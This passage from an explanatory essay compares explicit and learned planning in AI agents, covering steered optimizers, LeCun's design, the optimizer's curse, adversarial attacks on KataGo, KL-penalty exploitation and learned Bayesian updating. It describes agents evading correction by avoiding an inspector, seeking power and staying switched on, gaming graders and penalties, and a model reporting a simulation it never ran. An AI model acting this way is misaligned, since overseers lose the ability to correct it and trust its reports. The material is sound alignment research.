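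This equation gives an exact test of whether a value function fits the rewards. A learned value function satisfies the equation only approximately, and mainly in situations like those the agent has experienced. In a discussion with Byrnes, one commenter proposed that the value function should also almost never be catastrophically wrong, because being right on average is not enough. Byrnes suggested that the agent could do nothing whenever every available plan had a value below zero. Its value function could then be quite inaccurate, as long as it gave every catastrophic plan a negative value. This rule would not suit a robot in traffic, where doing nothing can also be dangerous.

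Byrnes calls this general type of agent a steered optimizer. Programmers write the algorithm that learns, plans and acts, and a second piece of code monitors the agent and sends it rewards.

| | Mesa-optimizer | Steered optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the planner? | Nobody; training finds it | Programmers |
| What does the outer layer do? | Scores the model and adjusts its weights, over perhaps millions of episodes | Sends rewards while the agent runs, perhaps in one long episode |
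| Where does the goal come from? | Training selects it along with the rest of the algorithm | The agent forms it by learning what leads to reward |
| Can people understand the inner layer? | Not without special tools | Yes at first, but less and less as it learns |

In Byrnes's rough account of the human brain, when someone tries a new food and finds it delicious, an older part of the brain sends a signal that gives the person a new goal. The person may then plan a trip to a different shop to buy the food again.

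Inner alignment in this design means that the goals the agent forms match the formula that produces its rewards. In training, the delivery robot could earn the same rewards by valuing intact parcels, pleased customers or presses of the green button. A perfect planner that maximises reward would pursue button presses. A steered optimizer might pursue any of the three. One of them may suit the designers better than the reward does, but the designers have not chosen which goal the agent will form.

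The agent may also try to avoid changes to its goals. Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses to try an addictive drug because they foresee that it would give them a new goal they don't want to have. Suppose a delivery robot's value function favours fast deliveries, and its world model predicts that an inspector will penalise speeding. The penalty would make the robot drive more slowly in future, so fewer parcels would arrive early. This outcome is bad by the robot's current values, so it takes a route that avoids the inspector. The robot works against people's corrections even though people wrote its entire planner.

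In 2020, Byrnes thought future human-level AI was at least about as likely to consist of steered optimizers as of mesa-optimizers. He did not know of any existing system that was clearly a steered optimizer.

### LeCun's planning agent

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, described a design of this kind in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its main parts are:

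1. A learned world model, which predicts what will follow from a sequence of actions.
2. An intrinsic cost module, which programmers fix in advance. It assigns a level of discomfort to each predicted state, for example for a low battery, damage or a nearby person in pain.
3. A trainable critic, which learns to predict how much intrinsic cost will come later.
4. An actor, which searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.

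Minimising expected cost is equivalent to maximising expected utility when utility is defined as negative cost. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* called the agent LeCun proposes "an optimizer by design" and thought it might be inner aligned if somebody worked out how to specify the cost. The reader expected many simple specifications to end in catastrophe.

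LeCun bases his case for safety on this explicit structure. His paper requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that learning cannot shift the agent towards bad behaviour. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a Paris talk in which he drew the same contrast with language models. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects built-in guardrails to make such systems safe by construction, and compares the task to making aeroplanes safe through careful engineering and regulation.

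In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) objects that LeCun's paper never explains how to write the cost module. To try to fill this gap, he suggests that developers could pay people to label video frames by whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. They could then train a network on these labels, freeze its weights and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

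The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. In one of Byrnes's examples, the robot straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin until they thank it for continuing. The people are close by, apparently joyful and full of praise, so the network could give the scene a perfect score. In another, the robot makes films of happy people and finds that certain visual textures raise the score further. Freezing the network stops its scoring from drifting but also leaves its errors uncorrected.

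The critic has the same weakness. An agent that can invent new technology can choose from a vast range of unfamiliar plans, and if the critic badly underestimates the cost of one of them, that plan will look very good. Searching for low-cost plans therefore also tends to turn up plans that the critic has misjudged.

Byrnes adds that some of the drives in LeCun's paper would push the agent away from human control. For example, a robot that avoids a low battery has a reason to secure a power supply that nobody can withhold. Removing the battery drive would not solve the problem, because useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give an agent reasons to gain resources and stay switched on.

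*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to Byrnes by proposing additions to the design. An "altruism controller" would track how much of each plan's appeal comes from concern for people and how much from power or resources, and make the agent replan if the balance looked unusual. The reply accepts that this controller could fail. Extra critics would be trained to judge whether a plan reflects sound ethics, science and reasoning. Byrnes answered that even if only one person's opinions on these subjects mattered, he would have no idea what code to write. Each addition is another learned judge, which may itself generalise badly.

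LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now developing this approach at his company, AMI Labs. The company is building world models that predict consequences and use those predictions to choose the best actions (Observer, *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race*, 2026). It says it aims, among other things, to make them "controllable and safe" (The News International, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). In a lecture reported in April, LeCun said that it might be dangerous to produce actions without being able to predict their consequences (Brown University, 2026). By October he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He also blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain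 them (Constantin, *'I think he's completely deluded'*, 2026).

Better predictions would prevent accidents that an agent causes by failing to foresee the effects of its actions. Byrnes's objection concerns an agent that predicts the consequences correctly but rates them wrongly. A tighter sandbox would limit the damage such an agent could do, but it would not correct the ratings.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

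An agent that chooses the plan with the highest estimated value tends to choose one it has overestimated, even when its estimates are right on average. Suppose it scores 100 equally good plans, each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The probability that all 100 errors are below x is Φ(x)^100, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. This probability is one half at about x = 2.46, so the largest error has a median of about 2.46. Its mean is about 2.5, which is how much the agent overrates its chosen plan on average.

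The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the general inequality, in which E stands for the average:

E[max Xₐ] ≥ max E[Xₐ]

In one example, an agent can stop with a reward of 0 or move to a place with many further actions, each worth −0.1 on average with a standard deviation of 1. Stopping is better. But if the agent has tried ten of those actions once each, the best result will average about 1.4, and the agent may well move because it takes that result as the value of moving.

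Economists call this the winner's curse, and decision researchers call it the optimizer's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that it can affect even a highly accurate model, because the optimisation systematically exploits whatever errors remain. Experts often overlook it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from one leading management journal and found that 53 used a method prone to this error to judge a policy's benefits.

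If the plans are equally good, the agent misjudges what it will get but loses nothing else. If the plans' true values also vary, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the plan with the highest estimate of the 100 has an estimated value of about 3.5 on average and a true value of about 1.8. The agent is too optimistic, but it still does far better than it would by choosing at random.

The agent can correct this optimism within the explicit rule by treating each score as evidence of a plan's utility. In this example, Bayes' theorem gives the plan's expected utility as its score divided by 1 + σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the score's error. Suppose a familiar plan scores 2 with σ = 0.5, and an unfamiliar one scores 5 with σ = 2. Their expected utilities are 1.6 and 1.0, so the agent should choose the familiar plan. The curse comes from treating learned scores as if they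 were already expected utilities. To avoid it, the agent has to estimate how unreliable each score is, which is hardest for plans unlike anything it has tried.

Rare, large errors do more harm. Suppose the scores are exact except for one plan in every thousand, which scores 10 but is worth −20.

| Plans considered | Chance that a flawed plan is among them | Average true value of the chosen plan |
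|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −11.5 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | −20 |

If developers tested this agent on fifty decisions with ten plans each, they would have a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The same value function would lead to disaster once the agent could consider thousands of plans.

### Attacks on KataGo

Errors of this kind can persist in very strong agents. KataGo, the leading open-source go program, has the same basic design as AlphaZero. Its code specifies the goal of winning, which is exactly what its designers intended.

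Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. They then gave KataGo a hand-written rule against passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attack lost all 1,000 games.

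Researchers trained a new attacker against the improved version of KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs beat it.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
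| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The games in this table are against KataGo without the rule about passing. More search helped, but only gradually. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games at each of the two largest search budgets, the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance.

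For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert go player, learned the method from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attack stopped working, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences by training new attackers against each.

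| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-picked positions (December 2023 network) | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with more positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences reliably stopped attacks that the program had already faced, and they made new ones harder to find. After the nine rounds, for example, a separately trained attacker won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Since the transformer had it too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training a program only against itself.

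Nothing in these games suggests that KataGo pursues anything except winning. It fails because its search uses wrong value estimates. An outside attacker also had to find the errors, whereas in Byrnes's scenario the agent's own planner finds them. The closest evidence for his scenario is the MuZero experiment in which a breadth-first search relied on unreliable value estimates for rarely tried moves and played worse than the network alone.

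More search helped KataGo but led to disaster in the example with flawed plans. KataGo's search follows the exact rules of go, so looking further ahead replaces estimates with facts and eventually reaches the capture. In the other example, the agent considers more plans but scores them all with the same flawed function. A household robot would often be closer to the second case, because it has no exact rules to search with and no final score to reach.

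### Staying close to a trusted person

Developers often try to prevent such exploitation by penalising an agent for departing from behaviour they trust. When they train a language model with rewards, for example, they usually penalise its distance from a base model that only imitates human text. The standard measure is the KL divergence,

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(x) × ln[π(x) ÷ β(x)]

where π(x) is the probability that the agent behaves in way x and β(x) is the probability that the base model does. If the agent always does something that the base model does once in 22,000 times, the penalty is ln(22,000), or about 10.

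Cohen and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the base model is a Bayesian model of a trusted person. For example, a model trained on limited observations of a driver who never drives on the pavement might still give pavement driving a probability of 1%. An agent that drives on the pavement 1% of the time and otherwise matches the model then has a penalty of zero, although its penalty relative to the real driver would be infinite.

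Their main theorem uses Solomonoff's prior and shows how an agent can exploit this uncertainty:

1. Take any hypothesis about the driver. A second hypothesis makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that the driver will do whatever scores highest on the agent's utility function.
2. The second hypothesis is longer by Δ bits, which describe the event, the utility function and a search for high-scoring plans.
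3. Nothing that the driver does before the event can distinguish the two hypotheses. The second one therefore keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first, however much data the model has.
4. Once the event happens, the agent can switch to a nearly optimal plan for a single penalty of about Δ bits.

If Δ is 30, the penalty is about 21 in the units of the formula, or about 0.00002 per step over a million steps. In the example of the robot's twenty-first morning, the hostile hypothesis also kept its weight by making the same predictions as the honest one until the moment that mattered. Here no hypothesis has to contain a hostile being, because the agent itself exploits the probability that the model leaves open.

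More data about the driver adds very little protection, because it rules out some simple events as triggers but always leaves others. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also tested the idea with an agent built on the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher and earned a reward of up to 1 for each positive reply from a student, played by the base model. They limited the total KL divergence in each conversation to 10 or 20. With a limit of 20, the agent used much of the allowed divergence early to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything. Empty replies counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each, and short exchanges left room for more replies. Continuing the pattern then added almost nothing to the divergence. With a limit of 10, the agent established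 the pattern only part of the time.

A limit of 10 would let the agent adopt permanent silence only if the base model produced it about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that so many real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's transcripts better than the agents' in 88.7% of comparisons for the limit of 20 and 84.7% for the limit of 10. Longer conversations did not weaken the effect, so developers who look only at the average penalty per word could miss the change.

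The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, while staying within a fairly strict limit. But Mixtral is not an exact Bayesian model, and the only damage was an unhelpful teacher. Silence is also simple anyway, so the result does not confirm that plans with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple.

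Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. As long as the correct model is on its shortlist, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so an agent that stays within the limit relative to the imitator also stays within it relative to the person. An action that the person would never take has an infinite penalty. But nobody has a practical version of this imitator, and the agent would need help, as the imitator does, and have some of the same limits on capability.

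### Agents that optimise a grader's verdict

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that designers should not build agents whose aim is a high score from a grader. The grader could be a person, a learned value function or a simulation of somebody's judgement. Such an agent has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates, no matter how well the grader judges ordinary plans.

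Suppose designers want an agent to produce diamonds, and Charles grades its plans. A grader-optimizer chooses the plan that Charles would think produces the most diamonds. By that standard, a plan that would convince Charles that fake stones are real is as good as one that produces diamonds. An agent that values diamonds themselves chooses the plan it expects to produce the most diamonds. It could still mistake a fake for a diamond, but it has no reason to look for a convincing fake, and it has a reason to improve how it checks. LeCun's planner is close to a grader-optimizer, since it searches for plans to which its cost module and critic assign a low cost.

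A defender of Turner's view pointed out that, with a grader-optimizer, designers have to make the agent care about the grader's verdict and also build a grader that the agent cannot fool. With an agent that values diamonds, they only have to instil the right value.

One critic replied that instilling a value and building a reliable grader both depend on judging an agent's plans accurately. Developers who misjudge plans in training will reward the wrong ones and instil the wrong value. If they could judge plans accurately, they would already have a reliable grader. The critic admitted that this argument was loose, because instilling a value might require judgements that are 80% reliable, while a grader under attack might need more than 99%.

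The defender answered that developers need to understand why an agent favours a plan, and that they might manage this even when the plan is too complicated to judge. The critic counted this as a way of evaluating plans. The defender still preferred to use that understanding to shape the agent's values, because a grader-optimizer would need checking for as long as it ran and would have no reason to keep those checks working. The critic leaned towards the grader-optimizer, because people do not know exactly what they want an agent to value and may prefer it to follow a process they approve of. Both agreed that neither design is obviously better.

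Turner's argument is a good reason not to combine a powerful search with a fixed, imperfect grader. However, an explicit decision rule does not provide an alternative, because it also needs a way to score plans. If that scoring is learned in training, designers still have to find out whether it tracks diamonds or only things that looked like diamonds in training.

### Looking for human goals in the world model

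A world model that predicts people well has to contain information about what they want. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes to extract this information and use it as the utility function of a hand-written search. The agent would work as follows:

1. Train a world model only to predict observations accurately.
2. Find the part of the model that represents one particular person, the operator, and estimate how that person behaves in both real and hypothetical situations.
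3. Infer which utility function best explains this behaviour.
4. Connect that function to a hand-written search, which looks for actions whose predicted results score highly on it.

The agent can learn concepts before anyone defines its goal, because the utility function applies to the world model's internal states. This order addresses the paperclip problem. As the world model improves, the estimate of the operator's goals should improve too.

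The third step gives each candidate utility function U a weight proportional to

2^(−K(U)) × 2^(g(U))

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U. The other quantity, g(U), measures how good the operator is at achieving U, in bits of optimisation: log₂(1/p) if a random way of behaving would do at least as well with probability p. With invented numbers, the calculation for a delivery driver might look like this:

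| Candidate goal | K | g | g − K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver parcels unbroken | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Keep the van moving | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Do exactly what the driver did, including every mistake | 65 | 60 | −5 |

The first goal gets 2^6 = 64 times the weight of the second and about 33,000 times the weight of the third. The method does not assume that people are rational. If the driver sometimes drops a parcel, a lower g usually explains this better than a complicated goal that includes dropping parcels.

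The proposal includes a program for a small example in which all the possible goals, behaviours and environments could be listed. A realistic version has harder problems to solve. Nobody knows, even in principle, how to identify all the computations that a neural network's world model carries out, or how to replace the operator's behaviour in it with a random alternative, as calculating g requires. The search for agents may also find chess programs, evolution or even thermometers, which can have simpler goals than people and achieve them more reliably. It might find hostile hypotheses too, so the method needs a very dependable way to recognise the operator. If people do not behave even approximately as if they maximised a utility function, the best match could be a simple goal whose highest-scoring outcomes the operator would reject.

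One reader doubted that all this mathematics was necessary. If researchers could find goals inside a world model, they could look for the ones that become active when the AI is talking to the operator. This might make it easier to recognise the operator, but researchers would still need to be able to find goals in a network.

The hand-written search also relies on learned parts. It uses trained shortcuts to run faster, and these could develop objectives of their own. The world model has to represent people to predict them, so it might also be capable of deceiving its developers. The proposal was to restrict how much computation the learned parts can do, in the hope of limiting these risks, but the design would not serve its purpose if the world model lacked the capacity to represent the operator.

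By the time they published the proposal, its authors had become less optimistic. One had first thought that inner misalignment was a secondary issue for agents of this type, but now considered it the main problem with the approach. Another had come to expect that the core of advanced AI would be a powerful search that a network learns for itself. Even if the designers of such a system managed to extract the operator's goals, they would have no hand-written search to connect those goals to.

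## Do trained networks acquire these rules without being given them?

Training can produce a network that updates almost exactly according to Bayes' theorem, without having the theorem written into its code. It can also produce a network that forms a plan and follows it. The evidence for updating is stronger, because researchers can compare a network's predictions with exact Bayesian ones. But a network can give the right answers without performing the calculation in the formula, as the delivery network with two stored links did when it matched the explicit rule all winter.

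### Learning after the weights stop changing

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network, which carries internal values from one step to the next, on a gambling task. On each trial the network pulls a left or a right lever. Each lever pays out with a probability that is fixed within an episode but changes between episodes. The network is not given these probabilities, and its only clues are its previous actions and rewards. After training it on a series of these problems, the researchers froze its weights and tested it on new ones.

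The network still improved within each episode of 100 trials. It tried both levers and then settled on the better one, taking longer when the levers were similar. The researchers measured regret, the expected reward lost by pulling the worse lever. If the levers give a reward with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, each wrong pull adds 0.5 to the regret. The network's regret was comparable to that of standard algorithms, including Gittins indices, which compute the Bayes-optimal choice. Since the weights could not change, the network must have learned through changes in its internal values.

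This learning also depended on the tasks the network was trained on. In one version, the two levers' payout probabilities always added up to one, and a network trained on that version found the better lever faster. It could do so because each pull gave information about both levers. If all probabilities are equally likely at the start, then by Bayes' theorem one payout from the left lever raises its expected probability from 1/2 to 2/3. The right lever's expected probability then falls to 1/3, whereas it would stay at 1/2 if the levers were independent.

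In another test, the payout probabilities were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile. Wang and Kurth-Nelson measured the network's learning rate, the fraction of the way its estimate moves toward each new result. The rate was higher in volatile periods, as it was for people doing the same task, and about 37% of the network's units tracked the volatility. These rates were orders of magnitude above the 0.00005 that the outer training algorithm used to adjust the weights, so the network was using a different learning procedure from the one that trained it.

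### Comparing a network with the exact rule

A good score on one gambling task does not show that a network is doing Bayesian updating. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested for this more directly, using ten prediction tasks and four lever tasks simple enough to have exact Bayesian solutions. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

In some of the tasks, a network predicts the tosses of a coin whose bias changes with every episode. If all biases are equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses as

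(h + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

In another version most coins favour tails, and the denominator becomes n + 6. After two heads in a row, the correct prediction is 3/4 in the first version and 3/8 in the second. The networks had to learn both the prior and how to update it from examples. Across ten training runs per task, their predictions were virtually indistinguishable from the exact ones. In the lever tasks they earned almost the same reward as the optimal agent.

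Mikulik and colleagues then compared what the two kinds of agent store. For a coin, the exact agent needs only the numbers of heads and tails. The researchers trained a small translator to turn a network's internal state into the exact agent's state, and the translated state still led to the right output. Translation in the other direction was less reliable, probably because the networks store more than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but a network may represent them differently, and one state of the exact agent cannot translate into two.

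The match between states is weak evidence by itself. In the lever tasks, networks with random weights often matched about as well as trained ones, because any large recurrent network keeps some trace of every input. The match between outputs is more informative, but a network can give perfect Bayesian predictions for a coin by keeping two counts and computing a fraction, without listing hypotheses about the coin's bias or multiplying a prior by a likelihood.

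*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses similar comparisons between exact predictions and those of small transformers, the type of network used in language models, and concludes that a trained network can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks. It does not follow that gradient descent itself performs Bayesian updating over possible weights, and the proofs about hostile hypotheses would apply to training only if it did.

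### A learning algorithm inside a transformer

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, worked out a mechanism by which a transformer could learn from its input. They proposed that the network fits a small model to the sequence so far and uses that model to predict what comes next. In the simplest case, the model is a single number Φ that multiplies each item s to give the next. The network reduces

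error(Φ) = ½ Σ (sₜ₊₁ − Φ × sₜ)²

For the sequence 1, 2, 4, one step of gradient descent from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.1 gives Φ = 1, so the next prediction is 4. Further steps give Φ = 1.5, then 1.75, and approach 2, for which the prediction is 8.

An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, can carry out the first step directly. It multiplies each earlier number by the current one, uses the result as a weight on the number that followed, and adds everything up:

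0.1 × (1 × 4 × 2 + 2 × 4 × 4) = 4

von Oswald and colleagues proved that suitable weights make a simplified attention layer do this for whole vectors of numbers. Repeating the same layer gives a biased and slower algorithm. They therefore also described an arrangement in which earlier layers transform the data so that one final step lands close to the best fit.

The proof shows only that such weights exist. To find out whether training produces them, the researchers trained transformers with seven attention layers to predict artificial sequences. The mechanism requires each observation to be paired with the one before it, so an early layer should do the pairing. After training, a simple decoder could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output. When single observations gave only partial information about the system, the decoder could recover several earlier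 observations. In the workshop version of the paper, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues add that the learned algorithm can solve new tasks from a few examples in the input.

Gradient descent of this kind can arrive at the Bayesian answer without calculating a probability. If the error includes a penalty of Φ² ÷ 2λ, the best fit for the sequence 1, 2, 4 is 10 ÷ (5 + 1/λ). Bayes' theorem gives the same average value for Φ if the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance λ, and the errors are normal with variance 1. With λ = 1, both methods give about 1.67.

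von Oswald and colleagues call the mechanism a mesa-optimizer, since training produced it and it reduces an error of its own. In Skalse's terms, it solves an optimisation problem but does not optimise its surroundings. Its objective is to fit the sequence, and these networks take no actions.

### Do language models update correctly?

Language models learn from far more varied text, and nobody can compute the exact posterior for most of it. Researchers can instead test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

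Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this with short texts about, for example, a reader's favourite novelist. They measured how much more probable a model made "Jane Austen" than "William Shakespeare", before and after the reader expressed a preference for social observers. They also measured how probable the model made that preference when the text had already named one author or the other. Under Bayes' theorem, the second measurement determines how much the first should change once the preference is stated.

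Over 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the expected and observed changes rose steadily with the size of the model, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model with almost 15 billion weights. But all the models changed their probabilities too little. In the Qwen model, which came closest, the change in the logarithm of the odds was on average 0.48 of what it should have been. A bridge robot with the same fault would raise its probability of ice from 0.2 to about 0.42 after a report of ice, instead of 0.69. The correlation does not reflect this fault, because a model whose changes in the logarithm of the odds were always half the correct size would still have a correlation of 1.

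The models in that study had no training beyond predicting text, and they answered without reasoning first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested more recent models with and without reasoning. In one task, a model chooses among six experiments to identify which of eight fictional proteins it has. The prompt contains the prior and all the necessary distributions, so an exact answer exists.

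Without reasoning, the models updated badly. The probability they assigned to the correct protein ended up more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, current open models came close to the exact posterior, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. A harder version of the task requires an integral with no simple solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, recognised that simulation was the right method, but when it could not run code, it reported results from a simulation it had not run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact agent.

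In this last case, ordinary code does the updating, so the rule is explicit again. However, the model wrote that code rather than its developers, and it could write something else next time. A user can still read and check the code, which nobody can yet do for updating inside the weights.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. If someone gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes that cannot both happen, a bookmaker can sell that person bets on both for 1.1 in total and never pay out more than 1. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, most of the models' answers allowed such a sure loss. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4. The models can apply the rules of probability to numbers in the same conversation,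 but they do not seem to draw on one stable set of probabilities.

### Teaching a language model to update

Developers can also train a language model to imitate the exact rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines models that Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to the same user and then learns which one the user preferred. It has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

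The researchers compared two versions of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, one trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant and the other on the user's true choices. Training on the recommendations worked better, even though the assistant is sometimes wrong, especially in early rounds. This is probably because the recommendations reflect only what a model could infer from the evidence so far, whereas the true choices also depend on preferences the user has not yet revealed.

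| | Trained on the exact assistant | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the exact assistant | 84% | 69% |
| Agreement when the explicit formula uses beliefs read from the network | 86% | 78% |
| Correct response to an implanted belief (about 50% by chance) | 77% | 52% |

For the second row, Tsvilodub and colleagues used simple decoders to read the model's estimate of the user's preferences from its middle layers, then used this estimate in the expected utility formula to choose recommendations. The version trained on the assistant gained only two percentage points, so it was already making nearly full use of what the researchers could decode. The other version gained nine points, which means it contained useful information that it did not use in its recommendations.

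The third row reports a test of whether the estimate affects the choice. The researchers averaged the model's internal values over 500 examples of users with a strong preference, such as a dislike of high prices, and blended this average into the model as it ran. The version trained on the assistant usually changed its recommendation when the implanted belief warranted a change, and kept it otherwise. Random values of the same size had almost no effect. Giving the weaker model the better model's beliefs raised its score from 52% to 61%, still well short of the better model's 77%, so the two also differ in how they use a belief.

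The explicit robot updates after each observation and carries one posterior forward, but the language model probably works differently. When information flow was restricted so that the model could only update step by step, its agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When it had to gather all the evidence at once instead, agreement fell only to 68%. Neither method fully accounts for the model's performance, but it seems to rely more on gathering the evidence at once.

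### Choices between gambles

Good updating gives an agent accurate probabilities, but the standard rule also requires preferences that fit a utility function. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested language models for such preferences. Imran and colleagues summarise two of the results. Larger models had fewer circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They were also more decisive and consistent, which Mazeika and colleagues took as a sign of completeness, meaning that the model can compare any two outcomes.

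Preferences without circles can be ranked, but expected utility requires more than a ranking. Suppose a model prefers a sure B to a coin toss between A and C. It should then also prefer a 50% chance of B to a 25% chance of A plus a 25% chance of C, if the remaining 50% is the same in both gambles. A model can rank A, B and C consistently and still fail this condition. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also tested gambles directly, comparing the utility they inferred for a gamble with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models.

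This is evidence that larger models choose more nearly as if they maximised expected utility, but not that they calculate an average. Decisiveness is also an imperfect sign of completeness, since an agent with complete preferences can be indifferent. Filbry and colleagues found inconsistent probabilities across separate conversations, so separate answers may not reflect a single stored utility function. A model could also rank described outcomes consistently but choose differently when it acts as an agent and has to work out the outcomes itself.

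### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Experiments on Sokoban provide better evidence about mechanism. In this puzzle a player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning alone. The network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box on a target, and lost 0.1 per step. Its code contained no tree search and no model of the game.

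The trained network solves more levels when it runs for a few extra steps before its first move. The extra time helps most on hard levels, long levels and levels where the first reward takes many steps to reach. A network that only stored fixed responses would gain little from this time. The researchers could also read the network's plan from its internal values, and they found that the plan influenced its actions. With some modifications, a network trained only on 10 × 10 levels with four boxes could play larger levels with more boxes.

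Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, partly worked out how this network plans. The network stores its plan for each square of the level in groups of internal values that represent particular directions of movement. Several of its mechanisms resemble bidirectional search, which builds a path forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two meet. With three options per step, searching ten steps from one end means checking 59,049 paths, while searching five steps from each end means checking only 486. Taufeeque and colleagues also identified parts of the network that act as a model of how the game changes and as a value function.

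Training gave the Sokoban network the same two parts that a hand-written planner needs. This is a stronger case for learned search than the look-ahead in Leela's network, because the Sokoban network had no programmed search to imitate. But earlier work on the Sokoban network could not rule out that it was using heuristics several steps long. And a value function that ranks routes to a target may not separately represent the goal of filling the targets.

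### Search, or only a response?

Safety researchers argued about the lever experiments in 2020, before most of this work. A popular forum post presented them as the spontaneous emergence of a learning algorithm, which suggested to some readers that mesa-optimizers might be common. Demski, who had distinguished selection from control a year earlier, asked which the network was doing. A "mesa-searcher" contains a search through options. A "mesa-controller" steers effectively towards some outcome by any means, perhaps by rules as simple as a thermostat's.

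Rohin Shah thought the experiments were almost no evidence of search. An agent that does not know which lever is better has to choose based on past rewards, so any successful training method will produce an agent that does this. Shah compared this to a network that plays the video game Pong and moves its paddle according to where the ball is. Shah also pointed out, and Hubinger agreed, that the experiments measured only how well the network behaved, which cannot reveal what algorithm its weights contain.

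The post's author replied that other researchers had trained a similar agent to find its way out of mazes, and that it was hard to imagine the agent doing this so quickly and reliably without something worth calling search. The lever experiments were also part of a theory of the human brain, in which the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex to become a separate learning system. If the theory is right, the human brain, the best-known general learner, developed in this way, and people certainly search. Shah answered that if "search" is defined this broadly, every generally intelligent agent is a mesa-optimizer by definition, so no experiment could change our estimate of how likely mesa-optimizers are.

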